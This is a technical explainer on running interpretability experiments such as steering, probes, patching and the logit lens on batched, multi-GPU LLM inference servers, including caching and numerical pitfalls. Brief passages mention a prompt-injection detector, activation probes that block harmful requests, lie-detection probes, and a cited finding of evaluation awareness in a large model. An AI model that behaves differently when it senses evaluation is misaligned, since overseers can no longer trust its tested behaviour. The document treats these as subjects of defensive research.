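Freeing an app's memory is harder because a CUDA graph records fixed memory addresses. ORIGAMI keeps those addresses unchanged and reassigns the physical memory behind them. Each layer's KV cache has a range of addresses, the last part of which has no physical memory attached. When an operator switches off a large app, ORIGAMI copies the app's data to the CPU, detaches the physical memory from the app's addresses and attaches it to the unused part of the KV cache's range. The larger KV cache lets the server handle more requests at once.

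Blum and colleagues tested nine apps one at a time on models from 8 to 123 billion parameters. They sent 250 requests, each with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, to servers running on A100 GPUs. On average, an app reduced throughput by 1.84%. In a separate test, they ran six apps together on Llama-3.1-8B. Switching the apps off one by one raised throughput by 9% in total, to the same level as plain vLLM.

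SAEs require far more computation than a steering vector, because every token passes through a large extra matrix. An SAE on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1%, depending on the model. SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8%, about five times as much, and reduced throughput by up to 30%.

Part of that loss comes from the memory the SAEs take up. On Llama-3.1-70B, with prompts and answers of 6,000 tokens each, five SAEs occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. Disabling the SAEs' kernels raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Returning the SAEs' memory to the KV cache raised it by another 20%, because about 50 requests could run at once instead of 35. When Blum and colleagues switched the SAEs on again, the server had to interrupt 15 of the running requests, whereas a simpler method would have interrupted all of them.

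### Speed and freedom

Blum and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with other tools and compared each with vLLM without steering.

| Tool | What it allows | Added time between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Custom functions at its hook points | 443% |
| nnsight | Any PyTorch operation on any activation | 154% |
| EasySteer, eager mode | All its steering methods | 148–510% |
| EasySteer, split graph | More complex steering | up to 68% |
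| EasySteer, one graph | Adding a single vector | close to ORIGAMI |
| ORIGAMI | Reading, writing and conditional writing with prepared kernels | 1.2% |

The figures for nnsight, TransformerLens and ORIGAMI are for steering one layer. EasySteer's eager mode ran four methods, some of them in many layers, so its range is not directly comparable.

Throughput fell more than these times suggest. If each step takes two and a half times as long and the batch size stays the same, throughput falls by 60%. With nnsight and TransformerLens it fell by at least 85%, so they must also have run fewer requests at once or spent much longer on prefill.

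The fastest tools require the researcher to decide the most in advance. With nnsight, a researcher can write an ordinary line of Python, look at the result and change the line. ORIGAMI is as fast as EasySteer's best mode and supports many more methods, but those methods must use one of its eight hook locations in a layer and kernels that avoid the CPU. It comes with 15 such kernels. For a new calculation, the researcher has to write another kernel, usually in Triton, a language for GPU programs. ORIGAMI does not check that a custom kernel is safe to record.

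IBM's vLLM-Hook shows the same compromise within one tool. It began with ordinary PyTorch hooks, which made the server several times slower when Yu and colleagues saved the residual stream of every layer. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that keeps vLLM's CUDA graphs by default. Within the graphs, this version supports three operations: saving hidden states, saving the queries and keys of attention heads, and steering. Each request can choose its own layers and vectors. Researchers can still attach free-form PyTorch hooks, but only in eager mode.

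vLLM-Hook saves queries and keys so that it can recompute attention weights for a few chosen heads after the forward pass. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) uses these weights to detect prompt injection, in which text in the input is meant to override the user's instructions. In a demonstration that took 1.06 seconds without detection, the detector added 1% to the running time, compared with 9% when the same model checked the input in a separate run. A steering demonstration took 2.7 seconds in vLLM, whether or not steering was applied, and 25 seconds in Hugging Face. These short runs show that the method works, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform on a busy server.

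vLLM has its own way to export hidden states, but it goes through the software for speculative decoding, in which a small drafter model guesses tokens for the large model to check. According to the project page of IBM's *vLLM.hook*, this means loading a drafter, which takes memory from the KV cache. The plug-in gives numerically equivalent activations without one. If the researcher needs only the last token of the prompt, the time to get it hardly depends on the prompt's length.

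A hook inside the graph can still be missing when the server runs, because vLLM saves and reuses compiled models and might load a copy compiled without the hook. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which uses activations to block harmful requests, adds the hook's settings to the key under which vLLM stores the compiled model. If the activations still aren't captured, the user gets a fixed refusal. An experiment needs a similar check, such as raising an error when a request comes back without its activations.

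### Adapters for each request

Servers can already give each request a slightly different model. A LoRA adapter is a pair of small matrices, A and B, that changes the output of a weight matrix W from Wx to Wx + BAx (up to a scaling factor). A company can train an adapter for each customer and run them all on one copy of the model. Punica provides a kernel that applies a different adapter to each request in a batch. S-LoRA keeps thousands of adapters in CPU memory and moves each one to the GPU when a request uses it.

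Some interventions fit this form exactly. To remove a direction d, a vector of length 1, from a component's output, the software computes

Wx − d(dᵀWx)

which is a LoRA adapter with B = −d and A = dᵀW. A server for adapters could therefore run this experiment with a different direction for every request. But a plain adapter cannot add a fixed steering vector, because BAx changes with the input x.

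Most other interventions do not fit either. Blum and colleagues point out that adapters all perform the same operation at known places and differ only in their weights. A probe has to return a value, the refusal app makes a decision at one layer and acts on it at others, and a patch replaces an activation with one from another run.

Adapters slow the server down even where they fit. *PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM's multi-adapter support on an H100 with Llama-3.1-8B. When each request used an adapter picked at random from up to 32 LoRA adapters of the smallest possible size, throughput was about half that of the plain model. The paper attributes this to the memory that the GPU must read for each adapter during decode. That explanation seems incomplete, because 32 adapters this small take up about 170 MB, roughly 1% of the size of the model's weights. The many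 extra kernels are probably a larger part of the cause.

Their solution is to apply the adapter only to the prompt. The changed keys and values stay in the KV cache and influence the answer, while decode runs as if there were no adapter. With 512 adapters on Llama-3.1-70B, this gave 1.9 times the throughput of ordinary LoRA. One of the two adapter types they tested changes the residual stream directly:

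h ← h + Bᵀ(Ah + b)

If A is zero, this adds the fixed vector Bᵀb, so ordinary steering is a special case.

Steering only the prompt could save the same time in an experiment. *CoRun* notes that servers commonly run prefill eagerly and use CUDA graphs only for decode, so this could also simplify the code. However, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found somewhat higher prediction errors in supervised training, even though they trained their adapters to work this way. A steering vector designed to act on every token may be much weaker when it acts only on the prompt.

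### Cached prefixes

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. With prefix caching, the server stores the keys and values it computes for that text in the first request and reuses them in later ones. This is safe if the same tokens always produce the same keys and values, which is no longer true when requests have different interventions.

Suppose that request A steers layer 10 at every token of a 1,000-token prompt, and request B uses the same prompt without steering. If A runs first, the cache contains keys and values from the steered model, and B's answer depends on them even though it should be unsteered. If B runs first, the server skips the prompt for A, so the hook never runs on those tokens and A is steered only from the first token that the server computes. The results depend on which request arrives first, and the outputs look plausible in both cases.

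Saving activations has the same problem, since a skipped token produces none. The server always computes the last token of the prompt, because it needs that token's logits. *Language Model Security Modules* therefore reads the prompt's activations only at that token, which is also enough for many probes. An experiment that needs activations from the whole prompt has to turn off prefix caching.

ORIGAMI does not support different apps for requests that share a cached prefix. The simplest fix is to disable the cache for the whole experiment. A faster fix is to include the intervention in the key the server uses to look up cached prefixes, so that only requests with the same layer, vector, strength and positions can share one.

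Requests can safely share some cached keys and values without any change. If all interventions start at token 900, counting from zero, the first 900 tokens have the same keys and values in every request. A steering experiment that changes only the answer can therefore share the entire prompt. In a conversation, though, the steered answer becomes part of the next prompt. Its cached keys and values come from the steered model, but if the server has dropped them, it will compute new ones without steering. Researchers have to choose whether to use steered or unsteered keys and values for earlier answers, and do the same in every conversation.

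### A shared model on remote GPUs

Running a server still requires enough GPUs for the model. NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric) is a shared service that keeps large open models loaded and runs experiments researchers send it. The researcher writes ordinary *nnsight* code and adds `remote=True`. The library turns the code into an intervention graph, which describes which activations to read, what to compute from them and where to put the results. The service inserts the graph's operations into its own run of the model.

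Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare NDIF with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, which lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Because one user's code could disturb another's experiment, each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF lets many users share one copy because it accepts only operations from a fixed list and gives them no direct access to the weights.

NDIF saves researchers the time needed to load a model but adds communication time. In tests with 32 John and Mary sentences, the added time per request was roughly constant across model sizes. When loading time was included, NDIF was faster than the researchers' own GPU node for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF loses this advantage when researchers run repeated experiments on a model already loaded on their own node.

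Results sent back from the service should be small. For 32 sentences of 15 tokens, the residual stream at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B is 126 MB, which takes about two seconds to transfer at 60 MB per second, the speed of one of the test networks. The 32 logit differences are only 128 bytes. It is just as important to pack patches into a few requests. If each round trip took half a second, sending the 1,008 patches of the Space Needle experiment separately would add more than eight minutes.

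nnsight also has a vLLM backend, which adds continuous batching but lacks some of the library's functions. Ko and Chen list gradients with respect to internal activations among the features that vLLM does not support well on its own. Attribution patching needs these gradients, so it is better suited to the ordinary Hugging Face version, where nnsight can run a backward pass.

### Patching sweeps on a server

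Most of these servers' tools are for steering and probes, and few of them offer patching directly. A steering tool can still run some patches. Suppose that the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and adds the vector

clean activation − corrupted activation

to the residual stream at one layer and one position. Nothing before that point has changed, so the stream there becomes the clean activation, apart from rounding. Each request can contain the same corrupted prompt with a different vector, layer and position. The server's log-probabilities are enough for the score, because the difference between two of them equals the difference between the two logits.

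vLLM-Lens accepts a vector, a layer, a scale and a list of positions, so it should be able to run such a sweep with prefix caching turned off. It cannot patch single heads exactly this way. A head's output also feeds the MLP in the same layer, and a vector added after the layer comes too late to change that MLP.

For short prompts, the server offers little gain, and the packed sweep in ordinary PyTorch is the better choice. A sweep over 32 layers and 15 positions of Llama-3.1-8B has 480 runs and 7,200 tokens, which is about 0.3 seconds of work for an H100. Scheduling 480 requests and running a Python hook for each could easily take longer than that. Continuous batching also has no waste to remove, because the prompts all have the same length and no run needs more than one output token.

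A server is much more useful when the model has to write an answer after each patch. Senthil Kumar's experiment generated its patched answers one at a time and took about a day for each of the larger models. A server could have decoded many of them together. For an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100, a decode step for 64 answers with 2,000 tokens of context each takes a little over twice as long as a step for one. At that rate, a day of generation would take about an hour.

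## Models split across several GPUs

Many models are too large for a single GPU. According to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner LLM Distributed Inference Workshop*, storing the weights and the KV cache for a 128,000-token request takes one H100 for Llama-3.1-8B, three for the 70B model and twelve for the 405B model. The 405B model's weights alone take 810 GB.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those written since February 2023 studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, although much better open models were available. They suspect that engineering is part of the reason, because experiment code for a very large model has to fit how the software splits the model across GPUs. Small models can't always replace large ones in experiments. *vLLM-Lens* cites work that found signs of evaluation awareness in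 the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

### Copies of a model that fits on one GPU

If the model fits on one GPU, each GPU can load its own copy and process a share of the inputs. This is called data parallelism, and it suits a patching sweep because the runs are independent. With eight GPUs, each takes 15,000 of the 120,000 head patches in GPT-2 XL, and the packed sweep takes about 11 seconds instead of 91, plus the time to load the copies. Each GPU runs the clean prompt itself, so the GPUs exchange nothing during the sweep. At the end, each returns 15,000 scores, or 60 kB.

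When runs start at the patched layer, patches in earlier layers take longer to run. If one GPU handles all the patches in layers 0 to 5, its runs pass through 45.5 of the 48 layers on average, compared with 24.5 for the whole sweep. The other GPUs finish early, and the sweep takes almost twice as long as it would with an even split. Giving every GPU an eighth of the patches in each layer avoids this.

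A copy can also occupy several GPUs, as in Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking, where each eight-GPU node ran its own copy.

### One layer on eight GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs, so they all work on the same tokens at once. The usual scheme comes from *Megatron-LM* (2019). In Llama-3.1-70B on eight GPUs, each GPU begins a layer with a complete copy of the residual stream, which is 8,192 numbers per token. The layer has 64 attention heads, and each GPU holds the weights for eight of them. Each GPU computes the queries, keys, values and attention weights for its own heads without exchanging data with the other GPUs.

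The GPU then multiplies its heads' outputs, z, by its own part of the output matrix, W. The result has the full 8,192 numbers, but contains only what those eight heads contribute. The layer needs the total:

attention output = W₀z₀ + W₁z₁ + … + W₇z₇

An all-reduce operation adds the eight vectors and gives the total to every GPU. Each GPU adds this total to its copy of the residual stream, so the copies stay identical.

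The MLP works the same way. Each GPU computes 3,584 of the 28,672 neurons, and a second all-reduce adds up their contributions. Each neuron's incoming weights are all on one GPU because the activation function is nonlinear and must be applied to the neuron's complete input. Splitting those weights across GPUs would require another exchange before the activation function is applied.

A forward pass through an 80-layer model performs 160 all-reduces. According to *Canzona* (2026), engineers typically keep tensor parallelism within one node to limit the delay from these frequent exchanges.

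In return, each GPU reads only 17.5 GB of weights per decode step, which takes 5.2 milliseconds instead of the 42 that one H100 would need to read all 140 GB. If each all-reduce takes 10 microseconds, communication adds 1.6 milliseconds per step. Smaller models gain less. Yu and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B without any capture and found that two GPUs ran a batch job 1.5 times as fast as one, and four GPUs ran it 2.25 times as fast. Running a separate copy on each of the four GPUs would have been close to four times as fast, so splitting a model that fits on one GPU is worthwhile only when individual answers need to finish sooner.

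### Where to read and where to write

Suppose that a researcher wants to patch head 37, counting from zero. GPU 0 holds heads 0 to 7, GPU 1 holds heads 8 to 15, and so on. Dividing 37 by 8 gives 4 with a remainder of 5, so the head is on GPU 4, where its local number is 5. In pseudo-code:

```
owner, local = divmod(37, 8)        # 4, 5
if this_gpu == owner:
    z[:, pos, local] = clean_head_37
```

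A hook that indexes head 37 directly raises an error, because each GPU's tensor has only eight heads. Leaving out the `if` is worse, because every GPU then patches its own local head 5, and the experiment changes heads 5, 13, 21, 29, 37, 45, 53 and 61 without warning.

The correct place for a hook depends on whether the value is local, partial or complete.

| Value | Where to read it | Where to add a vector |
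|---|---|---|
| Output of one head or neuron | On the GPU that holds it | On that GPU |
| Attention or MLP output before the all-reduce | On every GPU, then add the parts | On one GPU |
| Residual stream after the all-reduce | On any one GPU | On every GPU, identically |

Reading or editing activations at the wrong point rarely raises an error, because a partial output has the same shape as a complete one. In a model with 64 attention heads split across eight GPUs, a probe trained on GPU 0's attention output before the all-reduce sums the GPUs' outputs would learn only from heads 0 to 7. If all eight GPUs add a steering vector before the all-reduce, the sum contains it eight times, so a strength of 4 becomes 32.

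If only GPU 0 adds the vector after the all-reduce, its heads and neurons read a steered stream while the 56 heads on the other GPUs read the original. The copies stay different because later all-reduces add the same total to each. AWS's documentation for running models on Trainium chips describes how each device computes the logits for its own part of the vocabulary. For Llama, GPU 0 would compute 16,032 logits from the steered stream, and the other GPUs would compute the remaining 112,224 from unsteered streams. The model would still write text, but the steering would look weak or erratic.

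Goodfire captured the residual stream after the all-reduce that follows the MLP, when every GPU has a complete copy. Saving it on all eight GPUs would have increased the data from 33 TB to 264 TB. *vLLM-Lens* steers on every GPU but saves activations only on the first, as in the last row of the table. With DMI-Lib, the recording library by Yu and colleagues, each GPU saves whatever it holds, labelled with the GPU's number, so that a later program can join the parts. The GPUs exchange no extra data during the run, and recording added 1.7 to 3.3% to the running time of Qwen3-14B.

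Reading the residual stream from one GPU doesn't work under sequence parallelism, which AWS adds to tensor parallelism during prefill. Between exchanges of data, each device holds the stream for only some of the tokens. With a 2,000-token prompt split across eight devices, a hook on the first device would save vectors for only 250 of the tokens.

Attribution patching needs the gradient at the same complete point. The backward pass has its own all-reduces, which *Megatron-LM* places where the residual stream enters the heads and the MLP. Before an all-reduce sums the gradients across GPUs, each GPU's gradient covers only the effects that pass through its own heads or neurons. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the operator that performs this sum in the backward pass and does nothing in the forward pass. Code written only for inference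 can leave this operator out, and the gradients would then be wrong.

Edge patching takes extra communication, because an all-reduce gives each GPU only the sum of all the GPUs' outputs. To change what head 50 on GPU 6 receives from head 37 on GPU 4, the software has to send head 37's contribution separately, which adds 16 kB of traffic per token.

### Layers on different machines

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU or machine a block of consecutive layers. With four machines, Llama-3.1-70B might have layers 0 to 19 on machine 0, 20 to 39 on machine 1, 40 to 59 on machine 2 and 60 to 79 on machine 3. Activations then cross between machines only three times per pass, which suits slower links. Red Hat's *Distributed inference with vLLM* (2025) notes that this does not in itself make a single answer faster, because each token still has to go through every layer in turn. vLLM's *Parallelism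 scaling* describes the common combination of tensor parallelism across the GPUs in each machine and pipeline parallelism between machines.

Ordinary activation patching works well with this layout. It copies an activation from layer 30 of one run to layer 30 of another, so machine 1 can keep the clean activation and the patch moves no data between machines. For a patch from layer 15 to layer 65, machine 0 has to send the vector to machine 3. ORIGAMI's refusal intervention, which checks a condition at layer 12 and acts at layers 15 to 23, would also require communication, because machine 1 would need the result of that check from machine 0 before it could steer layers 20 to 23.

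When a model is split across four machines and only one batch is in progress, each machine works a quarter of the time. Servers therefore split the work into smaller batches that follow one another through the machines. A hundred batches take 103 steps to pass through all four, so a sweep of experiments keeps the machines busy almost all the time. However, splitting the work can break a hook that copies from the clean prompt in row 0, because that row may have gone through in an earlier batch. Each batch needs its own clean row, or the machine must save the clean values.

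Pipelining also removes most of the speedup from starting runs at the patched layer. Starting there halves the total computation, but every run still passes through machine 3, the last in the pipeline. Machine 3 still does 88% of its former work, so the sweep takes only 12% less time. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU skips its share of the work in the layers before the patch.

### Experts on different GPUs

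In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router scores the experts (the alternative MLPs) and sends each token to the highest-scoring ones. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer, and its router chooses eight for each token. Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs and sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts. Large deployments of Kimi K2 often use expert parallelism, according to vLLM (2026).

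An intervention can change which experts the router chooses. Suppose the router picks the eight experts with the highest scores for a token, and the eighth-highest score is 1.30 and the ninth-highest is 1.25. If a steering vector adds 0.10 to the ninth score and nothing to the eighth, the router sends the token's vector to the ninth expert instead of the eighth, perhaps on another GPU. The layer's output then jumps instead of changing smoothly. An ordinary gradient leaves out this jump because it is computed with the choice of experts fixed, so attribution patching's estimate of such a patch's effect can be badly wrong.

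Researchers can record the router's choices in the unpatched run and reuse them in the patched run. This separates the direct effect of the patch from the effect of rerouting, but it no longer measures how the patched model would behave if it did its own routing.

Adding a steering vector to every token may route many of them to the same few experts, and the whole layer then has to wait for the GPU that holds those experts. In some implementations, every GPU runs its own copy of the router. If the vector is added on only some of the GPUs, the copies can select different experts for the same token. The token may then lose an expert's contribution because each GPU's router assigns it to an expert on another GPU.

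Activations inside an expert are also scarce. If the router used all experts equally, each would process about 2% of tokens, so collecting 10 million vectors from one expert would take 480 million tokens. When patching, there may be no activation to copy because the clean run sent that token to a different expert.

### A logit lens on four GPUs

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built a system for reading and steering models under tensor parallelism. It applies the logit lens, which multiplies activations from intermediate layers by the model's final matrix to see which tokens score highest at each layer. Wrappers around the layers save the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of the newest token at each decode step. After the answer is complete, the system computes the logits in one batch for each layer and type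 of activation.

Delaying the multiplication saves memory and time. For 1,500 tokens of Llama-3.1-70B, the saved vectors take about 2 GB per type of activation, or 5.9 GB for all three. Storing full logits instead would take nearly 16 times as much memory. With three activations at each of 80 layers, every token produces 240 vectors. Multiplying them one by one during generation would mean reading the 2.1 GB final matrix 240 times per token, which would take about 0.16 seconds even with the matrix divided among the four RTX A6000 GPUs that Desai and colleagues used.

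Their speeds are for one answer at a time. The limits in the table assume that each GPU only reads weights, at 768 GB per second.

| Model | Measured tokens per second | Limit from memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | 380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 190 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.2 | 104 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.0 | 22 |

The small models run far below their limits, so most of the time goes to something other than reading weights, probably kernel launches and communication. The 70B result is hard to reconcile with the others because it leaves almost no time for the launches and all-reduces of 80 layers, yet the 32B model, with 64 layers, reached only 36% of its limit.

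Several problems in the paper are reasons to be cautious about its results. The caption of its speed summary still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results. The abstract lists speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but no measured average exceeds 28.5. The paper gives the time for a 1,500-token answer from the 70B model as 75 seconds in one place and 61.3 seconds in another. The steering results include layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers.

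Desai and colleagues also report a speedup of up to 41 times over an earlier logit-lens tool. Their version of that tool reruns the model for every layer, and avoiding these reruns could account for a factor of about 32 in a 32-layer model. The comparison therefore supports saving everything in one pass, but provides little evidence about how well the method scales across GPUs.

### Up to a trillion parameters

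*vLLM-Lens* supports data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. Its developers timed it on nodes with four H100s each by running three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs (pipeline × tensor) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 × 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 × 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 × 4 | 3 min 22 s |
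| GLM 5 (FP8) | 745 billion | 5 × 4 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 × 4 | 4 min 26 s |

The Kimi-K2.5 run used 71 GPU-minutes, which would cost less than $4 at $3 per GPU-hour. The model's weights would take 2 TB at two bytes each, more than the 1.28 TB of memory on 16 H100s, so the test must have used a smaller number format. The number of GPUs changes along with the model, so the times don't measure how speed depends on model size.

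The developers could not make the same comparison for nnsight's vLLM version, which ran out of memory when run on several nodes with more than 100 examples. The newer nnsight version had matched *vLLM-Lens* on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower in a provisional test on four. Researchers without such a cluster can use NDIF, where Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues split models as large as Llama 3.1 405B by tensor parallelism and run each intervention across all the parts.

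## Checking a fast implementation and reading published speed figures

A fast patching sweep can produce wrong scores that look plausible, so researchers can first test the code on patches with known results.

### Patches with a known result

The simplest test is to add a hook that changes nothing, which should leave the logits the same as those of the model without hooks. If they differ, the hook may be returning a tensor in another number format, dropping part of the layer's output or making PyTorch choose a different attention kernel. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tests whether language models can report changes to their own activations, includes an intervention that multiplies an activation by a chosen strength. Running it at a strength of 1, which leaves the activation unchanged, is a better test than a hook that only returns its input, because it runs the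 same code as the real intervention. A hook that never runs would also pass, so the researcher still needs the earlier test of setting a layer's output to zero.

Next, the researcher patches a run with its own activations, which should leave the score unchanged. If the score changes, the code is probably reading from one place and writing to another, such as a layer's input and its output. The saved values may also have changed after the hook saved them. A hook that runs `saved = h` stores a reference to the tensor, so a later operation can overwrite the saved values. Using `saved = h.clone()` prevents this by making a copy.

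Code that reads from and writes to the same wrong place passes that test, so the researcher next reruns about 50 patches from the packed sweep one at a time, using the simplest possible code, and compares the scores. The sample should include patches with large effects, since most errors don't change an effect of zero. It should also include the shortest prompts, because padding errors don't affect the longest prompt.

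Finally, the researcher copies the whole residual stream, at every position in one layer, from the clean run into the corrupted run. That stream is the only input to the later layers, so the logits must equal those of the clean run. If the score moves only part of the way to the clean run's value, the patch is missing something, such as one position or the second of vLLM's two tensors. The prompts need the same number of tokens, and the test covers only the next token. If the model goes on to write an answer, later tokens can differ even when the code is right, because the layers below the patch still use keys and values from the corrupted prompt.

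The same kind of check works for the other fast methods. An edge-patching mask of all 1s must reproduce the other run, and a mask of all 0s must reproduce the original run. For attribution patching, the researcher can move an activation 1% of the way to its new value and check that the exact effect is about 1% of the estimate for the full move. This check needs 32-bit numbers, because a 1% change is barely larger than one rounding step in bf16.

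### Why correct code rarely matches exactly

A bf16 number has eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 2 apart, so the order of an addition can change the result:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first line, 257 lies halfway between two bf16 numbers and rounds down to 256 both times. Matrix multiplications usually keep their running sums in 32 bits and round only at the end, which makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives one sum whose result depends on the order of addition in both bf16 and 32-bit, and another whose result depends on it only in bf16.

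Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that the order of additions in a language model's forward pass varies because the batch size changes. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives the same bits every time, so the cause is not GPU threads finishing at unpredictable times, as many people assume.

With a large batch, each processor on the GPU can compute whole outputs by itself. With a small batch, there are too few outputs to keep every processor busy, so the kernel may split each sum among several processors and add the parts afterwards. It may also switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order. In one test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows that began with the same row. The two results for that row should be mathematically identical, but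 they differed by up to 1,669. The test exaggerates the problem because each result is a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million that largely cancel.

Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention all contain such sums. In attention, the order of addition can also change when the server splits a prompt into chunks or takes part of it from a cache. Reusing a prefix in a patching sweep can therefore change the last digits too.

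Small numerical differences can lead a model to generate different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 were identical, but these kernels are slower. A job with Qwen3-8B that took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM took 55 seconds with a first version of the kernels and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

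Researchers can also use this explanation to test packed sweeps more strictly. According to Thinking Machines Lab, most matrix multiplication kernels give a row the same result at any position in a batch of fixed size. The researcher can therefore run a single patch in a full-sized batch, with unpatched copies of the prompt in the other rows, instead of in a batch of one. The score should then match the packed sweep bit for bit. A mismatch usually means an indexing error, although the results of a few kernels (the "stream-K" type) do depend on the row's position.

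### Hooks that change the rounding

A hook that only reads a value can still change the model's output if it splits a fused operation, because the split adds a rounding step. Yu and colleagues tested this for DMI-Lib by adding hooks to one kind of position at a time in Qwen3-0.6B, running on vLLM.

| Position of the hook | Output in bf16 | Output in fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Changed | Identical |
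| Values, head outputs, attention output | Identical | Identical |
| MLP input, hidden values and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalisation and logits | Identical | Identical |
| Attention scores and weights | Not accessible | Not accessible |

Queries and keys are probably sensitive because Qwen3 normalises and then rotates them, and a compiler can fuse those two steps. In fp32, the ordinary 32-bit format, memory holds as many digits as the calculation uses, so writing a value out loses nothing. Hooks on the residual stream also left the fp32 output identical.

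The results apply to one small model and one compiler, and another version of the compiler may fuse different steps. Anyone who changes the compiler or the model should repeat the test with a hook that changes nothing. The unpatched baseline should also run with the same hooks as the patched runs, so both have the same rounding.

### Setting a tolerance

A researcher can tell rounding error from a bug by repeating the failed comparison in fp32. Because fp32 has 24 significant binary digits and bf16 has 8, rounding errors should shrink by a factor of about 65,000. If a packed patch and a lone patch differ by 0.05 logits in bf16, they should differ by about a millionth in fp32. A difference that stays near 0.05 comes from a bug. The researcher has to turn off TF32 for this test, because it makes NVIDIA GPUs round the inputs of 32-bit multiplications to 11 significant binary digits.

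Rounding the final logits to bf16 often causes the largest error, and it is easy to avoid. Between 16 and 32, bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so an effect of 0.05 on a logit of 20 will show up as either 0 or 0.125. A score that compares "Mary" with "John" needs only two logits, which the GPU can compute in fp32 from the last residual stream vector with almost no extra computation.

Rounding in the earlier layers remains, and unpatched copies in the same batch will not reveal it, because they all round in the same way. Running about 200 of the real patches in both bf16 and fp32, with the same bf16 weights converted to 32 bits for the fp32 run, gives a better estimate of how much rounding changes the effects. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) uses a similar method on five models, measuring how far a bf16 run departs at each layer from a full fp32 run on an H100. Both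 runs receive the same tokens, so that one different word cannot change the rest of the text. Comparing layer by layer also helps with debugging, because rounding errors tend to build up gradually, while a misplaced patch causes a jump at one layer.

Suppose the effects in the two formats differ with a standard deviation of 0.02 logits. If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding alone would make about 320 patches in a sweep of 120,000 exceed a threshold of 0.06, but only about one exceed 0.09. Rounding errors may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so candidates near the threshold are worth rerunning in fp32.

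Averaging over prompts also reduces the effect of rounding error. Restoring head 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small raised the John and Mary score by only 0.02, which would be indistinguishable from rounding error in a single bf16 run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues averaged over 1,000 pairs of sentences, which reduces independent errors about 32-fold.

With enough data, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. Ferrara had over 11,000 pairs of runs, each with one run that had an intervention and one that didn't, and so estimated how large the effect could be as well as testing whether it differed from zero. The models' ability to tell the two kinds of run apart was within 0.15 percentage points of chance. In a patching sweep, "this head changes the score by less than 0.01" is likewise more useful than "no significant effect".

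Probes seem to need less care. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) supports an earlier finding that batch size barely changes a prompt's activations, and extends it to decoding. The Feynman test shows that written answers need more care, so a researcher who counts how many answers change after a patch should also count how many change when the patch does nothing and only the batch size differs.

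### Failures without an error message

The worst faults let the program finish and produce plausible numbers.

| Fault | What the researcher sees | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA graph replay skips the hook's Python code | No effect, or the same effect for every patch | Change the patch and check that the score changes |
| Padding shifts the positions | Odd results for short prompts only | Run the shortest prompt without padding |
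| An old hook is still attached | Effects that grow during the sweep | Run the baseline again at the end |
| A run reuses the cache of a patched run | Results that depend on the order | Run the same patches in reverse order |
| A hook runs at the wrong steps of generation | Steering that is too weak or too strong | Count the hook's calls |

Leftover hooks are common in notebooks. If a cell attaches a hook and then stops with an error, the line that removes the hook never runs. Running the cell again adds a second hook, so a steering strength of 4 becomes 8. Putting the removal in a `finally` block prevents this, because Python runs that block even after an error.

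Caches cause a similar problem in the Hugging Face library, where a forward pass adds its new keys and values to the cache object it receives. If two patching runs start from the same cached prefix, the second also attends to the first run's tokens unless each run gets its own copy of the cache.

Caching also determines when a hook acts. Ferrara's hooks deliberately change selected positions only while the model processes the prompt, not during later generation steps. A researcher who meant to steer the whole answer would get a much weaker intervention from them. For an answer of 500 tokens, a hook that acts throughout should run 500 times, once in prefill and 499 times in decode. A counter in the hook can check this, but with CUDA graphs it has to be a tensor on the GPU.

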